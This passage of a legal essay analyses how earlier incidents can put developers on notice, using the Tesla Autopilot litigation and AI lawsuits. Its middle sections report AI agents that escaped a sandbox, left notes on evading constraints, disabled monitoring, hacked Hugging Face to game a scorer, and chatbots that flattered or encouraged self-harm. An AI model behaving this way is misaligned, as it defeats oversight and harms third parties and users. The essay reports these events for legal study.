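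Bloom excluded all of the other 229 crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, had described 211 of them, in which a car on Autopilot hit an object or person in its path. Tesla had acknowledged the remaining 18 in formal written answers to the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs said that in every case Autopilot was on and the driver was not paying enough attention. But they did not give the year and model of the cars, what the cars had hit, how Tesla had changed Autopilot in the meantime, or which crashes came before McGee's. Bloom accepted that these details might turn out not to matter, but she could not tell without them.

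### The order of 20 July 2025

The trial began on 14 July, and the plaintiffs asked Bloom to reconsider, now offering the NHTSA crashes only to show that Tesla was on notice. In the same court's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), she agreed that this purpose called for a looser test of similarity, and she admitted the part of NHTSA's report that covered crashes before McGee's. The order's closing paragraph omits that time limit, but her reasoning depends on it.

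The plaintiffs still had not supplied the missing details for each crash. Instead, they pointed to two statements about Autopilot as a whole. In a 2023 report to NHTSA about the defect, Tesla wrote that driver inattention was an issue for cars with "any version of its Autopilot system". NHTSA had determined that the defect "existed regardless of model, year, hardware or software version". Since Tesla and NHTSA both said that the version made no difference, Bloom saw no need to compare versions. She cited the General Motors ignition-switch litigation, in which the court had also relied on a common defect that both GM and NHTSA had identified.

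Both statements were about the cars, but Tesla made its statement four years after McGee's crash, so it can't show what the company knew in April 2019. Bloom used the two statements to decide that the crashes were alike. The earlier crashes were the evidence of notice. The plaintiffs said they all involved an inattentive driver on Autopilot and an object directly in the car's path.

This reasoning can be criticized as hindsight. NHTSA saw a pattern after studying hundreds of crashes, but the pattern may have been much harder to see in the smaller number that had happened by April 2019. The order does not give that number. A court that follows Bloom should ask what a careful company would have learned from the early incidents at the time.

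She treated the 18 crashes in Tesla's written answers differently. Under the federal rules, a party can't withdraw a formal admission without the court's permission, so the jury could hear the admissions. But the plaintiffs could say nothing more about those crashes, because they had not shown that the crashes were similar.

### Updates after the sale

In a footnote to the second order, Bloom noted that Tesla could send new software to cars already on the road. Tesla could in theory have changed Autopilot's driver monitoring at almost any time before the crash, so what it learned after McGee bought the car "may be relevant as well".

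McGee had owned the car for only about three months, so the footnote added little time in his case, but it does cover the period when he received his 23 strikeouts. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the remedy in Tesla's later recall would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day and so prevented the crash.

Bloom's reasoning supports the man's argument that complaints about version 3 can count as notice if they came in after its release but before his own conversation.

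In the footnote, though, Bloom wrote only that later knowledge *may* be relevant as evidence, which doesn't create a duty to send out an update after every complaint. A complaint that arrives an hour before an injury leaves no time to respond. The reasoning also works poorly for a developer that publishes its model's weights for download, because it can't recall or change the copies other people are running.

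### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, about $43 million in total. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Stempel's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, it was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash.

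Tesla asked for judgment in its favor or a new trial, arguing in part that evidence of the other accidents had prejudiced the jury. In its motion, Tesla (2025) said that the Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind Bloom, has never accepted a looser test for notice. It cited decisions, including *Sorrels*, the case about the wet pool deck, in which that court applied the ordinary similarity test to what a defendant knew. Tesla also said that the trial-court rulings Bloom had relied on were about discovery and that the appeal rulings came from other circuits.

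The argument has some force, because the law on this point is less settled in Florida than in Texas or Utah. But the two tests may give similar results in practice. Under the wording Tesla prefers, from a 2023 Eleventh Circuit case against Ford, earlier incidents must be similar enough to support a reasonable inference about the defendant's knowledge or ability to foresee the accident. Under *Sorrels*, the required similarity also depends partly on how a party wants to use the evidence. A judge could admit many earlier incidents under Tesla's wording without calling the test relaxed.

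Tesla also objected that Bloom had allowed its written admissions into evidence while finding that the crashes in them had not been shown to be similar. Tesla counted eight such crashes, but Bloom counted 18 in her orders. The objection is reasonable, because an established fact can still be irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial. But Tesla had admitted knowing of crashes in which an inattentive driver had Autopilot's steering on, and a company's statement of what it knew is fairly direct evidence of notice.

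According to Tesla, Bloom told the jurors not to infer that a defect had caused any of the earlier incidents or that the circumstances were substantially similar, and to use the incidents only as evidence of what Tesla knew. Tesla thought this instruction was not enough, because the plaintiffs' lawyers could still tell the jury to punish the company for ignoring a string of similar accidents.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the rest of the verdict. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeal court ruled in a lawsuit over the Banner crash that the plaintiff could not seek punitive damages, because the evidence did not show that Tesla knew or should have known that Autopilot was likely to cause death or serious injury. Bloom had distinguished that case before trial because it seemed to lack evidence of Tesla's knowledge, and Tesla replied that the evidence in the two cases was much the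 same. A crash can help put a company on notice while falling far short of proving the gross negligence or intentional misconduct that Florida requires for punitive damages. Tesla could also point to its attempts at a fix, including a 2016 rule that disabled Autopilot for drivers who ignored repeated warnings, although that rule also suggests that Tesla knew about inattentive drivers three years before the crash.

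In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Stempel reports. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. No report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026.

The Eleventh Circuit may never rule on the other accidents. In its brief, the Chamber asks the court to consider whether Tesla should be liable at all for a reckless driver's conduct and whether the punitive award is lawful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), in a second brief for Tesla, addresses only punitive damages. If the court reverses on one of those grounds, Bloom's two orders will remain a trial judge's rulings, which other judges may follow but don't have to.

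### The eight facts as a checklist for a language model

No court has applied Bloom's list to a chatbot, but most of it can be adapted fairly easily. The table gives a chatbot equivalent for each fact and applies it to the dosing case.

| Fact about a crash | Equivalent for a language model | The dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Year and model of the car | The exact version, including its system prompt and safeguards | Version 1 for the complaints, version 3 for the injury |
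| Date | When the conversation took place and when the developer learned of it | First complaint eight months before version 3's release |
| Differences in Autopilot | What the developer changed between the versions, and what it kept | New examples of careful answers and a line about medicines; the rest is in the developer's files |
| Whether Autopilot was on | Whether the model itself gave the harmful answer, and with which tools and filters running | Yes, if the transcripts match what the users reported |
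| Type of collision | What the model did, and the harm or near miss that followed | Unsafe doses; the first woman took nothing, while the man has a lasting injury |
| Alleged defect | A flaw that would explain both incidents | Advice on doses becomes unreliable late in long conversations |
| Proof without hearsay | Transcripts, test results and the developer's own records | The developer's ticket, and its record of reproducing the problem |
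| Anything else | Length of the conversation, subject, wording, and how often the answer recurs on a rerun | Two hours about back pain; half the night about insomnia |

The man can fill in most of this from the complaints, the ticket and his own transcript. He will need discovery to fill in the row about differences, because only the developer knows what it carried over from version 1.

The developer will produce a long list of changes. Under the reasoning of 13 July, it would also have to explain why a particular change makes an overdose late in a conversation less likely. "We trained a larger model" doesn't explain that. A better answer would be that version 3 sends every dose through a separate program that checks it against the label, and that this program failed on the man's tablets for a reason unrelated to the length of the conversation. The version 1 complaints would then be much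 less relevant to what went wrong. The developer could also cite tests of version 3 in long conversations if it had run them and found no problem, but in the dosing case it closed the ticket instead.

The difference between painkillers and sleeping tablets would probably not keep the complaints out of evidence. It resembles the difference between a driver watching a movie and one looking for his phone, and a jury could consider it when deciding how much the complaints prove.

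Suppose the man's lawyers also find 229 support tickets tagged "medical", with no transcripts or version numbers. Bloom would likely have excluded these on 13 July, and her order of 20 July would help the man only if he had something like Tesla's 2023 report. It might be enough to have a memo in which the developer's engineers wrote that all its models become less accurate about doses as conversations get longer. If the developer avoids such memos, as a cynical lawyer might advise, by not investigating whether a problem affects all its models, it will also struggle to explain in court why the next version was different.

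### Where the comparison is weak

The defects in *Benavides* were mostly missing features. Tesla had not put a geofence or a driver-facing camera into its monitoring system, and since neither would appear until somebody added it, it is easy to believe that a 2015 car and a 2019 car shared the flaw. A chatbot's bad advice on doses, by contrast, is learned behaviour, which retraining can remove, weaken or bring back, and versions 1 and 3 may have no fixed hardware or even a single weight in common. The man's case would be closer to *Benavides* if he alleged that both versions lacked a safeguard, such as a check on doses, than if he alleged that both had learned to give the same bad advice.

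People also use chatbots in far more ways than Autopilot. The plaintiffs could describe hundreds of crashes in one sentence because in nearly all of them a car hit something in front of it. A description that covered hundreds of chatbot failures would have to be something like "gave a bad answer about health", which would reveal little about the danger of an overdose.

The man also has no equivalent of NHTSA's finding, which allowed Bloom to stop asking about versions in the second order. No US regulator appears to have found that a defect in a language model exists regardless of version. Without such a finding, a plaintiff must rely on the developer's own statements or pay an expert to show that the versions share a flaw, and the developer will have its own expert.

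The injured people in *Benavides* were also bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was a first, and that in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash the jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking. The man in the dosing case took the tablets himself, so a jury might put much of the blame on him even if it accepted the whole argument about notice.

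In one respect, a chatbot's versions are easier to compare than a car's. Nobody can repeat McGee's drive with Brown's software, but a developer that has kept version 1 and the first woman's transcript can run her conversation a thousand times on each version and count how often each one recommends an overdose.

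## What current lawsuits say AI developers already knew

Several plaintiffs are making arguments like the man's against real AI developers. Almost everything they say about what a developer knew is still an allegation. A plaintiff can open a lawsuit by alleging facts "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes them but hasn't proved them. A developer's own admissions are better evidence. Court findings would be better still, but there are hardly any.

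### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.) OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

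California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, which in law means endangering the community at large.

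Bonta may not have to prove notice for every part of his case, since a company can generally break the Unfair Competition Law without knowing it. But he also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and that accusation is much stronger if the company knew its safeguards weren't working. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Knowledge could also affect these penalties, because judges setting them consider how persistent and willful the misconduct was.

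Bonta's complaint alleges a foreseeable attack, but its introduction includes little about earlier incidents. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. The introduction doesn't date those signs or name the models, which he calls experimental. He adds that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task, and deliberately left off safeguards that it puts on its public models. If true, that shows OpenAI knew of a general danger, but a dated incident would help his case more.

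After the attack, OpenAI and others identified the specific incidents described in the introduction. The targets included code databases, informational websites, foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own internal systems. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta also cites two OpenAI reports from October and November. In the first, OpenAI said that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the second, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Because OpenAI published both reports after July, they don't by themselves prove what it knew then. They matter more to Bonta's request for a court order, which concerns the company's future conduct.

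Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The introduction doesn't define losing control or break down the incidents by model, date or seriousness, so they could range from an agent opening a web page without permission to one breaking into a company. Bonta blames OpenAI for these gaps, alleging that it refused to give his office detailed information. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

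A court would need two dates for each of the 80 incidents: when it happened and when OpenAI found out. If agents broke into a website in June and nobody at OpenAI discovered it until September, the break-in couldn't have given the company actual notice in July. It could still support constructive notice if decent monitoring would have caught it at the time, and poor monitoring is one of Bonta's main accusations.

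Judge Bloom would probably have treated a bare count of 80 as she treated the 229 undescribed crashes. But she let the jury hear Tesla's formal admissions about 18 of those crashes, and OpenAI's statement to Bonta's office is a little like those admissions, though less formal. A judge will probably decide this case without a jury, since California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that the Unfair Competition Law gives no right to a jury trial. The similarity test exists largely to protect jurors from prejudice and confusion, so the judge may well look at all 80 and decide how much each one proves.

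### OpenAI's own account of the warning signs

OpenAI's own disclosures are better evidence of notice than anything in the complaint's introduction. The company described the attack in a talk in early August and in a technical report on 26 August.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a video of the talk, dates the first break-in attempt to 8 May. OpenAI had begun training an experimental model the day before and accidentally gave one agent a task that required internet access, which the agent didn't have. The agent tried to break into a piece of internal software and failed. On 26 May, agents got indirect access to the internet for the first time. On 11 June, OpenAI began training another experimental model, which could read messages that earlier models had left for one another.

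Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the flaw they had been exploiting, according to Willison. The main part of the attack began four days later. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked.

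This resembles the dosing case, in which the developer reproduced the problem, patched it and closed the ticket. OpenAI fixed one flaw but was still running models that searched for flaws.

In the report, OpenAI concluded that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post summarizing the report, it wrote "should have" instead. The blog post's wording would help a plaintiff much more, since negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have done. Neither wording is an admission of negligence, because courts don't judge a company by hindsight, and one odd event among thousands of test runs may not have looked like the start of an attack.

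OpenAI employees had actual notice of unauthorized internet access about six weeks before the attack peaked. Two weeks before the peak, they investigated an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI wrote the report afterwards, but under Goldberg's reasoning in the wheel case, a later document can help prove what a company already knew.

OpenAI also called the attack a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. If the only fault was an insecure test environment, it matters little which model escaped. But if the models' own tendencies were also at fault, OpenAI can argue that the model behind most of the attack had different tendencies from the ones its staff had seen in May. Axios reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and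 an internal research model, and that the research model was the main driver.

Before OpenAI published the report, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote in a letter of 3 August that the company "was also on notice of the risks". They relied on press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests. News stories are poor evidence in court. The letter's demand that OpenAI preserve documents may be more useful, because it covers earlier intrusions by "any OpenAI model or agent". The tire maker in *Cooper Tire* wanted to hand over records on only a much narrower group of products.

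In February 2026, OpenAI also publicly rated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "high" for cyber risk, according to Fortune (2026). A watchdog group claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law with that model, which the company disputes. The rating is good evidence that OpenAI knew its models were becoming capable of serious attacks, but weaker evidence that it knew they would attack somebody without being told to.

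### Whether a failed attempt gives notice

No court appears to have decided whether a failed attempt by one AI model puts its developer on notice about the next model. OpenAI could argue that the attempt on 8 May showed that its defenses worked, and so gave it no reason to think they were weak.

A failed attempt is still evidence of what a model will try, even if it reveals little about whether the barrier will stop a better attempt. The next model is also usually more capable. OpenAI described the model it began training in June as "highly persistent", so it should have taken little comfort from a less persistent model's failure to get past the barrier. Axios reports that OpenAI also found it had sometimes rewarded agents in training after they got around restrictions, which is another reason to expect more attempts.

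Near misses usually count as warnings. The first woman in the dosing case took no tablets, but the developer still learned from her complaint that its chatbot recommended overdoses.

The May attempt and the July attack also had a similar trigger. The agent in May had an impossible task, and OpenAI found that its models misbehaved most when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time to work on it, according to Forlini. About the same pattern, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22% in the test. OpenAI could argue that the agents had different purposes. The agent in May was trying to complete its task, while METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that studied the attack at OpenAI's request, found that most agents in July had already worked out how to produce answers. Those agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the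 test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. That difference seems too small to keep the May attempt out of evidence, though it might reduce the weight the attempt is given.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody at OpenAI may have noticed the attempt in May. The company described it publicly in August, after an investigation. If nobody had read the record of the attempt, OpenAI had no actual notice, and it had constructive notice only if a reasonable developer would have read the record. The 15 attorneys general quote a press report that OpenAI's tests produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. That could excuse an engineer who missed one attempt, but it also suggests that the company was running more tests than it could monitor.

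If every failed attempt counted as notice, a developer would soon be on notice of nearly everything, because models in training often do strange things. The companies that monitored their models most carefully would also look the worst in court. A sensible rule would make the required response depend on how serious the attempt was. Logging may be enough when an agent asks for a file it isn't allowed to see, but if it attacks the software around it, the developer should check whether the next model could succeed. Whether failed attempts gave notice became less important for OpenAI in late May, when agents succeeded and staff saw them on the internet.

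### OpenAI's reply that every lab has this problem

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone. He also said that since July OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. Pusateri was speaking to the press, and OpenAI's lawyers may argue something different in court.

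The reply helps OpenAI on the question of breach. If no developer can reliably keep its agents under control, losing control of them doesn't by itself prove OpenAI was careless. A court will want to know what other labs were doing, and OpenAI would look better if their monitoring was no stronger than its own. But an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care, as Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the coal barges they were towing.

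The reply helps much less on foreseeability, because a reasonable lab would expect a problem that every lab has identified. Bonta could cite Pusateri's sentence to argue that the two sides already agree the problem was "entirely foreseeable."

OpenAI's best answer would be that Pusateri spoke in November and that, according to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacking by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. His statement therefore doesn't show that the labs had identified the problem by June. Bonta would need older evidence, such as published test results or the labs' internal records.

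A court might also compare his statement with Tesla's admission about "any version of its Autopilot system", which persuaded Bloom to stop comparing versions. The comparison is weak because Tesla was describing one problem, inattentive drivers, while misalignment covers behaviors as different as flattering a user and breaking into a server.

In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. They allege that all five companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Their evidence includes the Hugging Face attack, a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police, and executives' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe.

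Those warnings may not prove much about any particular harm. An executive's statement that AI might end the world doesn't show that the executive knew test agents were about to break into Hugging Face. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a similar inference when it held that 102 reports of sexual misconduct did not put Carnival on notice of one assault.

### The chatbot cases

The private suits over ChatGPT mostly concern one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued the company in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and that its own moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If the second allegation is true, OpenAI's systems held warnings about Adam himself while he was using GPT-4o. The dispute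 would then be whether an automatic flag that no employee reads counts as the company's knowledge.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The first two arguments concern fault and causation more than notice. The second may help his parents' case a little, because the repeated directions to seek help show that the chatbot had detected signs that something was wrong.

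On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The post is close to the memo that the man in the dosing case would want to find. OpenAI published it four months after Adam's death, so his parents would have to show that the company already knew this in April, when he died. Anyone harmed since then in a long conversation with a newer model could cite the post as evidence that OpenAI knew, and OpenAI would have to explain what it had changed.

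Other users and families have since brought similar suits over GPT-4o, and California courts have coordinated many of them. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. The complaint quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." The allegation supports constructive notice, just as skipped inspections count against a shop with a wet floor, but it isn't evidence of an earlier incident. Lines will also have to show that the missing weeks of testing would probably have revealed the danger.

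Jacob Irwin's case raises the version question most directly. According to Tech Justice Law's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he used ChatGPT effectively as a tool for two years until it changed "dramatically and without warning" in 2025. Because he says the older versions worked well, complaints about them are less useful to him, and evidence of what OpenAI learned about the change itself would help him more. OpenAI had actual notice that the model had become too flattering by late April 2025, when it withdrew the GPT-4o update responsible. That evidence of notice comes too late to help Adam Raine's parents in their case.

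Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that OpenAI was on notice about a user rather than a model. Doe alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated the account of a man who was stalking her, and that staff then restored it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded that it has continued to train ChatGPT to recognize distress and de-escalate conversations. A better model might have behaved differently with him, but a company that knows a particular user is dangerous still knows it after releasing a new version.

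Florida filed a broader suit against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) claims that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to Fortune (2026). In announcing the suit, the Attorney General said that OpenAI and Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings". He was describing ChatGPT as a whole, not a particular version. That avoids an argument about versions for now, but OpenAI will ask which warnings he means, who received them and which model they were about. A memo predicting that GPT-4o would encourage suicidal teenagers would be powerful evidence in a case about that harm, unlike a general plea to slow down.

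### How the earlier incidents would fare

The table lists the main incidents and warnings in these disputes. The last column is a prediction based on the federal cases, since no court has applied the similarity test to any of these incidents. California courts also relax the test when a plaintiff offers earlier incidents only to show notice.

| Earlier incident or warning | Status | Same developer? | Same version? | Before the harm? | Likely result |
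|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access seen in late May; alert of 27 June | OpenAI's own account | Yes | Unclear; several experimental models were involved | Yes | Strong evidence of notice |
| Failed attempt of 8 May | OpenAI's own account | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Similar enough, if staff knew or should have known of it |
| Over 80 losses of control | Alleged by California, citing OpenAI | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Weak until someone describes each one |
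| Other attacks identified after July | Alleged by California; OpenAI has confirmed some | Yes | Varies or not stated | Discovered afterwards | Little use for actual notice in July; more use for a court order |
| Incidents at other labs | Alleged by the nonprofits; Anthropic and Meta have disclosed some | No | No | Mostly disclosed afterwards | Weak against OpenAI for July, stronger for later harms |
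| Flags on Adam Raine's messages | Alleged | Yes | Yes, GPT-4o | Yes | Strong; they concern the same user |
| GPT-4o's shortened testing | Alleged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not an incident, but supports constructive notice |
| Deactivated account in the Doe case | Alleged | Yes | Matters little | Yes | Strong on the danger from that user |
| Warnings that Florida says OpenAI ignored | Alleged | Yes | ChatGPT in general | Yes, according to Florida | Depends on what the warnings described |

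The 80 losses of control could be stronger evidence than the June alert if, for example, 30 of them were escapes from the same test environment before July and OpenAI's staff knew about them. If most were trivial or came later, Bonta may have put too much weight on the number.

### What courts have decided

Courts have decided very little of this. Plaintiffs still most often cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a May 2025 ruling from the federal trial court in Orlando. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

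Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the plaintiff's facts were true and decide only whether they would support a valid claim. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and other judges don't have to follow her ruling.

Part of Conway's order does concern knowledge gained from an earlier model. Garcia had also sued Google, where Character's founders worked on a language model called LaMDA before leaving to start the company. She alleged that people inside Google had raised concerns about the technology's dangers. Conway held that Garcia's allegations supported an inference that Google knew Character was distributing a defective product. At least one judge has therefore accepted, when deciding whether a claim could proceed, that concerns about one model can help show knowledge about a later one from a different company. The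 parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether Google knew.

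## How broadly to define a failure class

In most of the disputes so far, the injured side described the danger more broadly than the defendant did. Oscar Jackson's widow complained about multi-piece wheels in general, while the manufacturers talked about one ring on one base, and both descriptions were accurate.

Two British cases about burns show that the outcome can depend on how broadly a court describes the danger. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a burn from a paraffin lamp was foreseeable, even if an explosion wasn't. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby.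 His lawyers argued that a splash was foreseeable and would also have burned him. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because nobody knew that the cover could cause an eruption. If the judges had described the danger as "burns from hot liquid", he would probably have won.

US courts have no settled rule for choosing a description either. Legal scholar Zipursky (2009) refers to the "accordion-like meaning" of foreseeability in negligence law.

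### The dosing case at four levels

The table describes the man's injury in four ways, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Description of the failure | Earlier incidents that match | What the developer had notice of | What a careful developer would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| This prompt: a bad answer to the exact words the man typed | None | Nothing | Ordinary testing |
| Unsafe doses, late in long conversations | The three complaints | A particular danger and what triggers it | Run long conversations about medicines before releasing version 3 |
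| Unsafe medical advice | The three complaints, and any others about symptoms, diets and so on | Medicine is a risky subject | Test medical answers in general |
| The model can be wrong | Every complaint about a mistake | Something everybody knows | Put a general caution on the screen |

Hardly any two users type the same thing over two hours, so if a failure counted as a repeat only when the prompts matched exactly, a developer would almost never be on notice. That definition is too narrow for a product that millions of people talk to in their own words.

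The broadest description of the failure makes it easy for the man to show that the developer had notice, but it doesn't help him much. The only precaution it suggests is the warning already on the screen, and he also knew that chatbots make mistakes. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that users should bear more responsibility the better they can judge the risk of relying on an AI system. The man could hardly have known that advice on doses gets worse as a conversation goes on.

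Defining the failure class as "unsafe medical advice" would let him cite more complaints, but it leaves out the length of the conversation. The developer could reply that it took the complaints seriously, tested version 3 on 10,000 short medical questions and found nothing wrong. "Unsafe doses, late in long conversations" is his best definition because three complaints match it and it points to a test the developer didn't run.

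### What legal scholars propose

Abungu is most concerned with the duty stage, where a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. Oregon's courts in effect presume foreseeability at this stage. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also start with a presumption but let strong policy reasons override it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error, and the judge might dismiss the case.

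Abungu would have these courts ask only whether the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent caused a personal injury. The developer could still argue later that it had taken reasonable care or that the specific harm was unforeseeable. The proposal covers only agents that work with little or no human oversight, so it probably excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. The category is also nearly as broad as "the model can be wrong", so it can establish that a developer has to be careful without identifying what the developer has to be careful about.

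Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would instead have courts read foreseeability generously at the proximate cause stage. A developer that should have anticipated the general risk could then be liable even if it couldn't have anticipated the specific harm. This would help the man if the developer said that it could have foreseen an overdose of painkillers but not of sleeping tablets. Weil gives his reason in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast. He argues that AI systems endanger people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and that a company will take enough care only if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Abungu would leave proximate cause as it is, because juries already consider the facts of each case and both sides have a fair chance.

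Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) argues that negligence law already requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and that AI errors fall into familiar categories, such as a misread scan or a car crash. Herbosch therefore wants to adjust existing law rather than create a new regime. One adjustment would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, for which a company is liable however careful it was. But the argument about familiar categories assumes that AI systems do specific tasks, and he accepts that it may no longer hold as they become more general. The assumption is already doubtful for a chatbot that discusses sleeping tablets, divorce and car repairs.

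Courts may disagree about how broadly to define a failure class. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept" and say judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. They expect states to differ over AI misuse, as states have over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. If they are right, some judges will decide who ought to pay and then choose a description of the failure that supports that result. A developer with users in every state should therefore not rely on the narrowest description.

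The proposals mostly concern different stages of a case, so they conflict less than they seem to. A broad category makes sense when a judge is deciding whether a developer owes its users any care. When a jury is deciding breach, meaning whether this developer was careless with version 3, it needs a description of the failure specific enough to suggest a precaution. None of these scholars offers a rule for choosing that description.

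Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way around the problem. He would let the plaintiff go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or something that clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. Recommending an overdose might well qualify. The man could then get to the jury without the old complaints and would need them only to persuade it.

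### The objection that hindsight makes everything foreseeable

After an injury, a lawyer can nearly always find some description that covers both the injury and an earlier complaint. The man's lawyers know to look at the length of conversations because he was hurt in a long one. When the three complaints came in, the developer might equally have seen a problem with painkillers, or with users who were in pain.

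People are bad at ignoring what they know about an outcome. In Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), some participants decided whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Others saw similar evidence but were told that a flood had happened, and most thought the city had been negligent not to take the precautions. Warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

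In law, the reply is that hindsight isn't the standard. Weil makes a similar point about punitive damages in the AXRP interview. He would have jurors ask how much risk the people who trained and released a system should have expected. He says the way the system failed is some evidence of that, but jurors shouldn't read too much into it.

The flood experiment suggests that telling jurors this won't be enough, so it helps to have them try writing the description using only records that existed before version 3 came out. In the dosing case, the developer had reproduced the problem. If it recorded that the bad answers appeared in long conversations and not in short ones, the description "unsafe doses, late in long conversations" was available months before the man was hurt. If the notes don't cover length, his lawyers have to show that a reasonable investigation would have found that pattern.

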